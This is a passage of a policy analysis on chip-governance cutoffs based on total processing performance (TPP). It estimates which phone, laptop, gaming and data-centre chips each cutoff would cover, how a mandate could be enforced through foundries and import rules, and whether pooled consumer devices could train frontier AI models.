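Density matters because a buyer can combine several small, efficient chips to replace one large one. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 is in the stricter class, 3A090.a, if its die is no larger than 270 mm². The formula counts only the area of dies with the non-planar transistors of newer processes, so a camera chip made at 28 nm normally has no density value.

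The class expressly includes neural processors and vision processors. Phone and camera chips fall outside it because of their scores and their purpose. Neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it is not designed or marketed for data centres. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act also has a data-centre limit.

A gaming card that scores 4,800 or more is in the class, but its exporter may be able to use one of two exceptions instead of applying for a licence. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that an exporter to China or another arms-embargoed country must notify the bureau and wait 25 days. Exports to most other restricted countries need no notice. Both exceptions require a written purchase order.

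These thresholds stayed the same in a large revision in late 2026. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November changed which countries and data centres need licences, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule did not change the chips' technical parameters. The rule also removed an exception called Low Processing Performance, which, despite its name, was for chips in class 3A090.a, not low-end ones.

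The other TPP limits in the rules are much higher. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, which scores about 15,800, is below both limits. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to a total of more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Current US policy gives no indication of a cutoff in the hundreds or as low as 40.

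### Scores of real products

A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The lower cutoffs considered here, 1,600, 300 and 40, correspond to 200 trillion, 37.5 trillion and 5 trillion. The TPP values in the table come from applying the formula to vendors' published peak rates, counting only the neural processor (NPU) for phone and laptop chips.

| Product | Advertised peak, trillions per second | TPP |
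|---|---|---|
| Google Edge TPU, small accelerator | 4 (8-bit) | 32 |
| Rockchip RK3588, NPU | 6 (8-bit) | 48 |
| Hailo-10H, edge accelerator | 40 (4-bit) | 160 |
| Hailo-8, edge accelerator | 26 (8-bit) | 208 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super, module | 67 (8-bit, sparse) | 268 |
| Apple A18 Pro, phone NPU | 35 (8-bit assumed) | 280 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V, laptop NPU | 48 (8-bit) | 384 |
| AMD Ryzen AI 300, laptop NPU | 50 (8-bit) | 400 |
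| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite, laptop NPU | 80 (8-bit) | 640 |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, module | 275 (8-bit, sparse) | 1,100 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060, gaming card | 614 (4-bit, sparse) | 1,228 |
| Axelera Metis, edge accelerator | 214 (8-bit) | 1,712 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080, gaming card | 1,801 (4-bit, sparse) | 3,602 |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000, robot module | 2,070 (4-bit, sparse) | 4,140 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 D, gaming card for China | 2,375 (4-bit, sparse) | 4,750 |
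| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming card | 3,352 (4-bit, sparse) | 6,704 |

Of these products, only the RTX 5090 reaches 4,800. The RTX 5090 D falls 1 per cent short because Nvidia designed it for a market where reaching the cutoff would have required permission to sell it there. The cutoff of 300 falls in the middle of the current range of phone and laptop NPUs, so a small difference in speed, or in how it is counted, determines whether a chip is covered. Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC is just above this cutoff, at 320.

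Some vendors don't publish enough information to calculate a chip's score. Qualcomm usually gives a new phone NPU's speed only as a percentage improvement over the last one. Apple gives a rate but not the bit length. It quoted 18 trillion operations per second for the Neural Engine in its M3 laptop chip and 38 trillion for the M4. If the M3's figure is for 16-bit operations and the M4's is for 8-bit, as chip analysts generally assume, multiplying rate by bit length gives scores of 288 and 304. A cutoff of 300 would then require governance features in the M4 but not in the M3, whose score is only about 5 per cent lower.

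A regulator could calculate the score from the design instead:

TPP = 2 × number of multipliers × clock speed in terahertz × bit length

A chip's score depends on its clock speed, which firmware can change after sale. An NPU with 16,384 8-bit multipliers scores 315 at 1.2 GHz and 288 at 1.1 GHz. In December 2024, Nvidia released software that raised the Jetson Orin Nano from 40 to 67 trillion sparse operations per second, and its score from 160 to 268. The update also worked on modules that customers already owned. Under a cutoff of 200, those modules would have gone from exempt to covered, though they might lack the required circuits. A rule would have to base the score on the highest clock speed the silicon can sustain, or forbid such updates.

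### Sparse figures, 4-bit figures and the rest of the chip

Vendors advertise the largest number they can. To calculate TPP, a regulator has to halve sparse figures and multiply by the bit length, so doubling the speed at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's TPP. For Nvidia's sparse 4-bit figures, TPP is therefore twice the advertised number.

Skipping these steps would put several products on the wrong side of a cutoff. The Jetson AGX Orin's advertised 275 trillion operations per second would give a score of 2,200 instead of 1,100, so it would appear to exceed 1,600. Treating the Hailo-10H's 40 trillion as 8-bit operations would give 320 instead of 160. With both mistakes, the Jetson T5000 would score 16,560, slightly more than an H100.

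Deciding whether to count the whole chip's performance, as the export rules do, is harder because graphics blocks are now often faster than the NPUs on the same chip.

| Chip | NPU or AI accelerator only | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro | 280 | About 340 |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V | 384 | 960 |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3, fastest version | 400 | 1,440 |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | 420 | 1,100 |

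Intel publishes a rate for each part of its chips. In the 200V, the NPU contributes 48 trillion operations per second, the graphics block 67 trillion and the processor cores 5 trillion. The processor cores alone score 40, so the lowest cutoff, if applied to the whole chip, would cover many laptops that have no NPU.

Apple doesn't publish a rate for the A18 Pro's graphics block, so the table uses outside estimates of about 2 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is enough to put the chip above 300. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, most of them now with a chip of this class or newer. The decision whether to count the graphics block could therefore add or remove more devices than there are data-centre accelerators in the world.

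Whole-chip counting also covers products that people don't buy for AI, such as game consoles. The graphics block in Sony's PlayStation 5 performs about 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 329. The faster PlayStation 5 Pro is advertised at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 2,400.

The regulation's wording doesn't make clear whether to add up the scores of different kinds of core on the same chip. Nvidia's gaming cards contain *tensor cores*, which do the arithmetic of neural networks, and ordinary graphics cores, which can also multiply and add. The scores in the first table count only the tensor cores. Adding the RTX 5090 D's graphics cores, which perform about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, would raise its score from 4,750 to about 8,100. Nvidia evidently did not add them when it designed that card. The two kinds of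 core share circuits and can't both run at full speed, which is a fair reason to leave one out. But an NPU and a graphics block in a laptop also share memory and a power limit, so the same reasoning might apply to them. A low cutoff would need an explicit rule on which processing units to add together.

### How many designs, vendors and chips

No public source counts chips by TPP, so the estimates below combine several sources that each cover part of the market. Epoch AI's database of machine-learning hardware lists the performance of well over a hundred accelerators, but it is strongest on data-centre chips and leaves out most phone, laptop and camera chips. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's survey of AI accelerators covers a wider range, from chips that use milliwatts to whole data-centre systems. However, it includes only products with published figures for both peak speed and power, which many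 camera-chip vendors don't provide. Neither source records sales, and both include discontinued products.

Sales figures have the opposite weakness. The market-research company IDC estimated that about 1.26 billion phones shipped in 2025, but it groups them by brand, not by NPU speed. The memory shortage probably reduced the total to around 1.1 billion in 2026. In August 2025, before the shortage became severe, Gartner forecast shipments of 78 million PCs with an NPU that year and 143 million in 2026. Its count includes PCs with older NPUs that perform about 10 trillion operations per second and score about 80, well above the lowest cutoff but far below 300.

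In the next table, the lower end of each range mostly reflects a rule that counts only NPUs and other dedicated AI circuits, while the upper end mostly reflects a rule that counts the whole chip. The split within each group is a judgement based on the kinds of product on sale.

| Product group | Units sold a year | Covered at 300 | Covered at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.1–1.26 billion | 100–400 million | 600 million–1.1 billion |
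| PC processors | 250–285 million | 60–180 million | 80–285 million |
| Tablets and game consoles | 175–190 million | 12–100 million | 65–150 million |
| Separate graphics chips in PCs | 60–75 million | 55–75 million | 60–75 million |
| Data-centre accelerators | 10–25 million | 10–25 million | 10–25 million |
| Cars, cameras, robots and industrial devices | Unknown | 10–40 million | 40–150 million |

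The last row is the least reliable. Companies that make edge chips rarely publish sales by model, and one model may be used in hundreds of products from different manufacturers. The number of car chips is easier to bound because the world produces about 90 million cars a year, but the number of AI chips per car ranges from none to several.

The totals for the two lower cutoffs are the sums of the groups. They count each chip design once, even if the vendor sells it under several names at different speeds. Counting every name would make the totals perhaps three to five times as high, since Intel and AMD each sell dozens of processors based on a few designs.

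| Cutoff | Designs on sale | Vendors | Chips sold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 50–100 | 25–40 | 10–25 million |
| 1,600 | 80–160 | 35–60 | 25–65 million |
| 300 | 150–350 | 50–100 | 250–800 million |
| 40 | 350–800 | 100–200 | 0.9–1.8 billion |

**A cutoff of 4,800** would cover data-centre accelerators from companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, along with the fastest gaming cards. It may also cover a few Chinese car chips. For example, the carmaker XPeng advertises 750 trillion operations per second for its Turing chip, which would score 6,000 if those are dense 8-bit operations.

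**At 1,600**, the cutoff mainly adds gaming cards. It doesn't cover the most popular ones, the RTX 5060 and 5060 Ti, which score 1,228 and about 1,520, but it covers the RTX 5070 and above, as well as several cards from AMD and Intel. It also covers the Jetson T5000 and the Metis accelerator from Axelera, a small Dutch company. The export rules exempt all these products at this level because none is for data centres, so a governance rule that copied the number but not the exemption would be much broader than the export rules.

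At a cutoff of 300, the number of chips covered is uncertain by a factor of three, mostly because the iPhone and other flagship phones are close to the cutoff. Each new generation also moves more products above it, so any estimate for 2026 will be too low for 2028 unless the regulator raises the cutoff.

**At a cutoff of 40**, the rule would cover most phones above the cheapest models and most edge accelerators sold as separate chips. It would not cover Google's Edge TPU, the STM32N6 microcontroller or most cheap camera chips, which usually perform between half a trillion and 4 trillion operations per second, for scores of 4 to 32. This would exempt the vendors who could least afford the features on each chip, but small companies such as Hailo would still be covered. A cutoff low enough to include the camera chips, about 4, would also cover many ordinary processor cores.

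Lowering the cutoff from the highest level to the lowest raises the midpoint for annual sales about 75-fold, but the midpoint for designs about eightfold and for vendors less than fivefold. A few companies account for most of the extra sales. Counterpoint estimates that MediaTek, Qualcomm and Apple supply more than three-quarters of all phone processors.

### Which vendors a mandate could reach

A government can give direct orders to companies in its own territory. It can also put conditions on foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) or on imports of finished goods. The table groups example vendors by the route a joint US and allied mandate would probably use.

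| Home of the vendor | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm, Google | Ambarella, SiMa.ai | Direct |
| Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | MediaTek, Samsung, Sony | Novatek, DeepX | Direct if their governments join; otherwise foundries |
| Europe | NXP, STMicroelectronics, Infineon | Axelera | Direct if the EU joins; otherwise partly foundries |
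| Israel | None of comparable size | Hailo, Mobileye | Direct if Israel joins; otherwise foundries |
| China, using foreign foundries | Xiaomi | Rockchip, Horizon Robotics | Foundries |
| China, using Chinese foundries | Huawei | Many camera-chip vendors | Import rules |

Some companies use more than one foundry, so a chip's place in the last two rows can change from one product to the next.

The United States already regulates chips through foundries, where TPP alone is hard to enforce. In the original January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that designers may understate a chip's performance, that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also order dies that look harmless and have another company package them into a faster product. The bureau therefore turned to facts that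 a foundry can verify, mainly the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

Under that rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below belongs in class 3A090.a. One way to overcome the presumption is to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Flagship phone chips have around 20 billion transistors, so they pass without anyone measuring their TPP.

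The November 2026 rule closed this way out for many foreign designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, certain other restricted countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They generally need to be on the bureau's approved list or qualify as "authorized". Foundries have to check the locations of the designer and its parent separately, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening a design office in Taiwan.

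The presumption could cover even low-end chips. Rockchip's RK3588 is made on an 8 nm process and scores 48. If Rockchip is not an approved designer, a foundry would apparently have to presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator and get a licence before shipping it. The presumption binds only foundries and packagers, so a reseller can rely on the chip's real score. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies based in Israel can't qualify as authorized either, and predicts immediate disruption for unapproved designers of advanced chips there. That could affect edge-chip designers such as Hailo.

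A governance mandate could use the same machinery, requiring a root of trust instead of a licence, but it would need a different test because transistor count is a poor guide to AI performance in small chips. The H100 scores about 200 points per billion transistors. The A18 Pro's NPU scores about 14 per billion when all the chip's transistors are counted, because most of a phone chip is used for other tasks. A transistor limit low enough to catch every chip scoring above 300 would also catch many network and storage chips that have no NPU.

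Enforcement through foundries is also weaker for chips made on older processes. The bureau's presumption doesn't cover processes older than 16/14 nm, and many camera chips use 28 or 22 nm. A rule could cover these too, and Taiwanese foundries would probably obey it if their government agreed. But Chinese foundries such as SMIC and Hua Hong also offer processes in this range, so a Chinese designer who objected to the features could move production to them. SMIC already makes Huawei's phone chips on a much more advanced process.

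That leaves import rules, which apply to the finished camera or phone. They give a vendor a strong reason to comply if it depends on customers in the United States or Europe, but none if it sells only in China or in other countries outside the mandate. They are also difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell from the outside which chip a camera contains, and the importer may not know whether its supplier changed the chip mid-year.

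Phones would be easier to cover than the number of brands suggests, because most Chinese phone makers buy their processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek. A mandate on those two companies would put governance features into phones sold in China as well as the United States. The main exception at the top of the market is Huawei, which has about 4 per cent of the world's phones. Unisoc, another Chinese designer, supplies a larger share, but mostly for cheap phones that may fall below a cutoff of 40. In cameras and industrial devices, however, companies outside the mandating countries could supply a large share of the chips. A low cutoff would therefore cover most of the chips above it but leave a substantial minority of vendors out of direct reach.

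### The regulator's workload

A regulator would have to register each covered design, review a laboratory's report on it and answer requests for exemptions. If vendors replace about a third of their designs every year, and each design on sale leads to two exemption requests a year, the numbers would be:

| Cutoff | Registrations in the first year | New test reports in each later year | Exemption requests a year |
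|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 50–100 | 17–33 | 100–200 |
| 1,600 | 80–160 | 27–53 | 160–320 |
| 300 | 150–350 | 50–117 | 300–700 |
| 40 | 350–800 | 117–267 | 700–1,600 |

Both rates are assumptions, and the table leaves out tests of revised firmware. Even so, the figures at the lowest cutoff are within the range that export officials already handle. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2025 rule to bring in 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 submissions related to two licence exceptions. It estimated that the paperwork for those submissions would take 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each. That estimate covers only the time a company needs to fill in a form, so it doesn't indicate how long an engineer would need to check a meter.

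The bureau's record on designers is less reassuring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for companies to apply for approved status from 13 April 2026 to 31 December, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. The bureau expected the extension to produce only 20 more approved designers and 75 requests for advice. A cutoff of 40 could involve five to ten times that many vendors, and the regulator would have to assess their chips as well as their ownership.

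**At a cutoff of 4,800 TPP**, much of the information already exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires applicants for an export licence to state the total TPP of each item and attach a purchase order, and it normally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. The November rule also requires some exporters to report each product's name, stock number, TPP and quantity every month. Most vendors at this level have compliance staff who know the formula. Gaming cards would account for many of the exemption requests.

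At a cutoff of 1,600, the regulator would have to decide whether to exempt games consoles, workstations and robot modules by type. An exemption based on marketing would be simple to write, but a buyer can put a gaming card in a server however it is marketed. The export rules allow such an exemption below 4,800 despite this risk.

At a cutoff of 300, disputes about measurement would take up more time. A vendor whose chip scores 310 has a reason to argue that the score should be calculated at a different clock speed or without the graphics block. Manufacturers plan launches around a fixed date, so the regulator would need its own engineers or a trusted laboratory to settle such cases before a phone went on sale. A 25-day notice like the one for gaming cards would be tolerable once per chip design but unworkable for every shipment.

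**At 40**, much of the work would concern exempt chips. Importers and foundries would want proof that a chip scores 32 and not 48, just as the bureau's foundry rule makes companies prove that ordinary logic chips are not data-centre accelerators. Vendors of the hundreds of microcontrollers and camera chips below the cutoff would have to produce a data sheet or test report to stay exempt. The regulator could accept signed declarations and check a sample, but it could not easily punish a Shenzhen company with no office abroad for a false declaration.

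The workload would be far larger if the regulator registered devices instead of chips. Manufacturers counted about 6,000 models of connected cameras in India's market alone, more than seven times the highest estimate of chip designs above 40 worldwide. Registering chips would keep the numbers manageable, but the regulator would have to trust each device maker to leave the features switched on.

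## What would covering low-end chips add to control over frontier training?

Governance features in phone, laptop and small edge chips would add almost nothing to control over the training of the most capable models. Phones' small memories and slow connections would keep them from training such a model, even though about 1.3 million flagship phones match the theoretical computing speed of 10,000 data-centre accelerators. No large run is known to have relied on phones. Buyers can, however, put gaming cards and the fastest robot modules in racks and wire them together, so lowering the cutoff from a TPP of 4,800 to about 1,600 would add some control. Lowering it much further would not.

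### 1.3 million phones against 10,000 accelerators

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Each accelerator has 192 GB of memory and performs 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. The neural processor in Apple's A18 Pro performs 35 trillion, probably at 8 bits. The number of phones needed is therefore:

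10,000 × 4,500 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.29 million

Apple sells that many iPhones in less than three days. The table compares the two groups, assuming each phone has 4 GB of memory free for training and can read it at 60 GB per second. The phone's upload speed is the typical home figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| | 10,000 accelerators | 1.29 million phones |
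|---|---|---|
| Memory per device | 192 GB | 4 GB |
| Total memory | 1,900 TB | 5,100 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 80,000 TB per second | 77,000 TB per second |
| Network speed per device | 400 gigabits per second | 60 megabits per second |
| Total network speed | 4,000 terabits per second | 77 terabits per second |

The phones have more memory in total and almost the same memory bandwidth, but their memory is split into 4 GB pieces with a slow connection between them. Training takes far more memory than running a finished model, because the chip also has to store the corrections it is making. The largest models that Rahman fits into groups of accelerators imply about 14 to 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. At 14 bytes per parameter, a phone could hold a model of about 290 million parameters during training. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese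 model from 2024, has 671 billion, so a single copy in training would fill about 2,350 phones.

Those phones would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre update one another several times a second. Rahman assumes a delay of 100 milliseconds on a consumer connection. With that delay, a signal would take almost four minutes to pass down a chain of 2,350 phones, excluding computation time. The phones could use some of the waiting time by working on many batches of data at once, but each batch in progress also needs memory.

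Each phone could instead train its own complete model and exchange updates only occasionally. Epoch AI calculates that, at 60 megabits per second and without compression, participants could synchronise at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes. Compression would raise that limit, but the phone's memory would still limit the model to about 290 million parameters. Even if trained very thoroughly, a model that small would not be a frontier model.

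Phones are also busy for much of the day, and they slow down when they get hot. If each phone were free for eight hours a night and heat halved its speed, the project would need six times as many, or 7.7 million. If every owner unplugged the phone after those eight hours, a chain of 2,350 phones would lose one about every 12 seconds. Splitting the work also wastes computation. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates from published experiments that 10,000 participants need six times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same performance. That factor would raise the total to 46 million phones, and the waste would probably be greater with so many participants.

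Number formats and software are further obstacles. Developers normally train with floating-point numbers, which can represent very small corrections to a model. Phone makers design neural processors mainly to run finished models with 8-bit integers, though some of these processors also handle 16-bit floating-point numbers more slowly. The processors' software rarely supports training, so a developer might have to write training code separately for each chip family.

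A buyer could avoid slow home connections by putting the phones in a warehouse and wiring them together. At an assumed 5 watts each, 1.29 million phones would draw about 6 megawatts. But this cluster would be visible, and a rule on clusters could cover it without a special circuit in any phone. It would also be well short of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres at the end of 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is 17 million phones on paper.

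### What people have trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. Only community training is relevant to low-end chips, because a company with several large sites has no use for phones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres before they spread a training run across distant sites.

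Most community projects use some version of DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each participant trains a copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change to its copy. The researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cut network traffic 500-fold. Later methods also compress what the participants send.

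INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect, was an early large example. It has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train, on servers with eight H100s each. Covenant-72B, which Rahman in May 2026 called the largest published run based on DiLoCo, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations. It matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B used a similar fraction.

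Some projects do use consumer hardware. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, divides a model into parts small enough for gaming cards, and volunteers have trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with text generated on more than 800 machines. Small devices might be most useful for generating text, which requires much less communication than updating the model. But even at 4 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, four times the free memory assumed for a phone.

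Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers for its review, which describes no training runs on phones, laptops or edge chips. A volunteer may have joined a training run with a gaming laptop, but no large project is known to have depended on such machines.

The best evidence that pooling could matter comes from Folding@home, a project outside AI in which volunteers simulate proteins on their computers. It reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that in 100 days a network of that speed could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI still doesn't expect them to catch up this decade, because it doubts that their organisers can gather enough hardware.

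### Gaming cards and robot modules

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704 and 32 GB of memory, so about 54,000 of these cards have the same total TPP as the 10,000 accelerators. Matching that total would take about 87,000 Jetson T5000 robot modules, which each have a TPP of 4,140 and 128 GB of memory. Both can run at high speed for months if the owner provides power and cooling, and both work with standard training software. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

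Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that gaming cards may offer better value for AI than data-centre chips, but would probably still exempt them. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice any state or large company that used the cards on a large scale, and they doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile to matter. Their doubt about supply seems too optimistic for a run as small as the example. Its 54,000 cards are less than 0.1 per cent of the separate graphics chips sold for PCs each year, although most of those chips are much slower than an RTX 5090.

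Their better argument is that nobody could realistically recall the cards people already own, so restricting new ones would do little to stop a malicious buyer for years. Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper measure, encouraging vendors to sell consumer chips with restricted abilities, as with games consoles that won't run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking could provide the incentive.

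### Why someone might want a low cutoff

Vendors can design chips just below any cutoff. The table shows how many such chips would match the peak arithmetic of the 10,000 accelerators, each with a TPP of 36,000.

| Cutoff | Chips just below it needed | Typical products just below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 75,000 | Fast gaming cards, robot modules |
| 1,600 | 225,000 | Mid-range gaming cards |
| 300 | 1.2 million | Phone neural processors, small accelerators |
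| 40 | 9 million | Camera chips |

A lower cutoff therefore makes it harder to assemble a large system from exempt chips. But regulators can also use a performance-density test, as the US export rules do, to stop vendors from exploiting a high cutoff. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 version of those rules successfully covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

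The developers of decentralised training make the strongest claims about pooling. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* finds "no core technical blocker" to training by volunteers, although it acknowledges that internet connections are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says networks of small actors could train capable models if developers can divide the work into tasks that fit consumer hardware. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this outcome, and neither work calls for governance features in phones. If these claims are right, a rule that covers only data-centre chips will miss more and more training.

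Better algorithms could have the same effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. An RTX 5090 running for a year at 30 per cent of its peak performs about 8 × 10^21 operations. Algorithms would have to become about 12,600 times as efficient for one card to achieve in that year what now takes 10^26 operations. That would take almost nine years at a factor of 3 and a little over two at a factor of 60, if the gains applied fully to such a small machine.

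Barnett thinks that governance through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if one gaming card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient, rather than put governance hardware in every gaming card. Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power. They think leading developers would stay ahead and could use their models to build defences.

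The two views rest on different aims. A government that wants to oversee the leading developers can raise its cutoff as chips improve, but one that wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability has to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including devices in people's homes.

The spread of capable models is a separate problem from training. TPP is a poor test for controlling which models people run because it takes no account of memory. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators can run on a few of them. The leading open models take up about 1 TB, as much as the free memory of 250 phones. Two of the desktops Apple has sold with 512 GB of memory could just about hold one, though each probably has a TPP below 1,600.

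### Rules on clusters, memory and connections

A regulator can also set limits on groups of chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty requiring registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman thinks developers could still do very large training runs by linking many smaller clusters, and proposes adding a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the total memory of 16 H100s. The table shows how many devices would reach each limit.

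| Device | To reach the computing limit | To reach the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 38 | 40 |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 62 | 10 |
| Phone with an A18 Pro and 8 GB | 905 | 160 |

The memory limit makes the most difference for robot modules, which have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Both limits should count only devices that someone has connected to compute together, because a phone shop could easily have 160 phones in its stockroom.

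A former US rule avoided this problem by also setting a threshold for network speed. According to Ansari, Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. About 2.9 million phones together would reach the first threshold, but a typical home upload speed is some 1,700 times too slow for the second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

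Other proposals would limit the connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", in which chips can communicate quickly only within a group chosen in advance, and an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the identity of its partners and a regulator decides how many it may have. Ansari mentions a limit of 1 GB per second outside an approved group but considers such restrictions speculative when built into the chip. These limits also offer little protection against decentralised training, because 1 GB per second is more than 130 times a typical home upload speed and people have already trained models over ordinary internet connections. Phones have no fast chip-to-chip link to restrict.

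Rules on large clusters are weakest against a pool of chips spread across thousands of homes, because no single site is large enough to have to register. Rahman expects monitoring of internet traffic to fail and puts more trust in chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections. Features in each chip, such as usage licences and location checks, could also help. O'Gara and colleagues think decentralised training would undermine them less than it would undermine limits on cluster size. This is the best reason to consider these features for gaming cards.

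The same reasoning fails for phones because coverage would have to be almost complete. If one per cent of the phones sold each year escaped the rule, at least 11 million would be exempt, more than eight times as many as in the example. Huawei alone sells about four times that many, and a US or allied mandate could hardly reach it. Each accelerator that escaped would matter far more than a phone, but accelerators can actually train a frontier model.

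### Controlling personal devices is a different aim

Researchers who favour hardware governance mostly want to leave small users alone. O'Gara and colleagues consider it more feasible and more desirable to focus on a handful of frontier developers than on start-ups and academics. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so a rule limited to those chips can leave almost all other computing unaffected.

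Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, made a similar distinction in the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, where he said US export controls concerned chips for AI training in data centres, not simpler ones like those in washing machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, recommends excluding small-scale AI computing from such controls. This advice fits the phone example, since including phones would impose costs on a billion owners a year to block a route to frontier training that nobody has shown to work.

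Finding a pool of phones training a model would also require intrusive data, because a meter's total doesn't show what a phone was computing. To recognise a training run, a regulator would need to know which programs ran and when, or compare how millions of people use their phones. O'Gara and colleagues warn that extending oversight to the many participants in decentralised training would increase privacy concerns.

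Some governments might still want to monitor what models do on personal devices, for example to detect a model helping someone develop a biological weapon. A proposal to do this would need its own justification, because a phone could run a harmful model without taking part in training. Ansari thinks Arm's newer security architecture could be useful for monitoring models on edge devices, but not for overseeing frontier training in the near term.

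### The range in which coverage still helps

Lowering the cutoff from 4,800 to 1,600 would mainly add gaming cards and robot modules. People can build clusters from these products, so the features would give a regulator some extra control, mainly over pools of chips too scattered for a cluster rule to catch. At a single large site, registering clusters by computing power and memory would achieve much the same without changing any chip.

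The gain from lowering the cutoff shrinks quickly between 1,600 and about 1,000. A cutoff of 1,000 would add the RTX 5060 and the Jetson AGX Orin, but it would also cover Intel's fastest laptop processors if the regulator counted the whole chip. Below 1,000, most of the added chips are in phones, ordinary laptops and small devices. A regulator would have a reason to go lower if somebody trained a competitive model mainly on such devices, even one the size of Covenant-72B.
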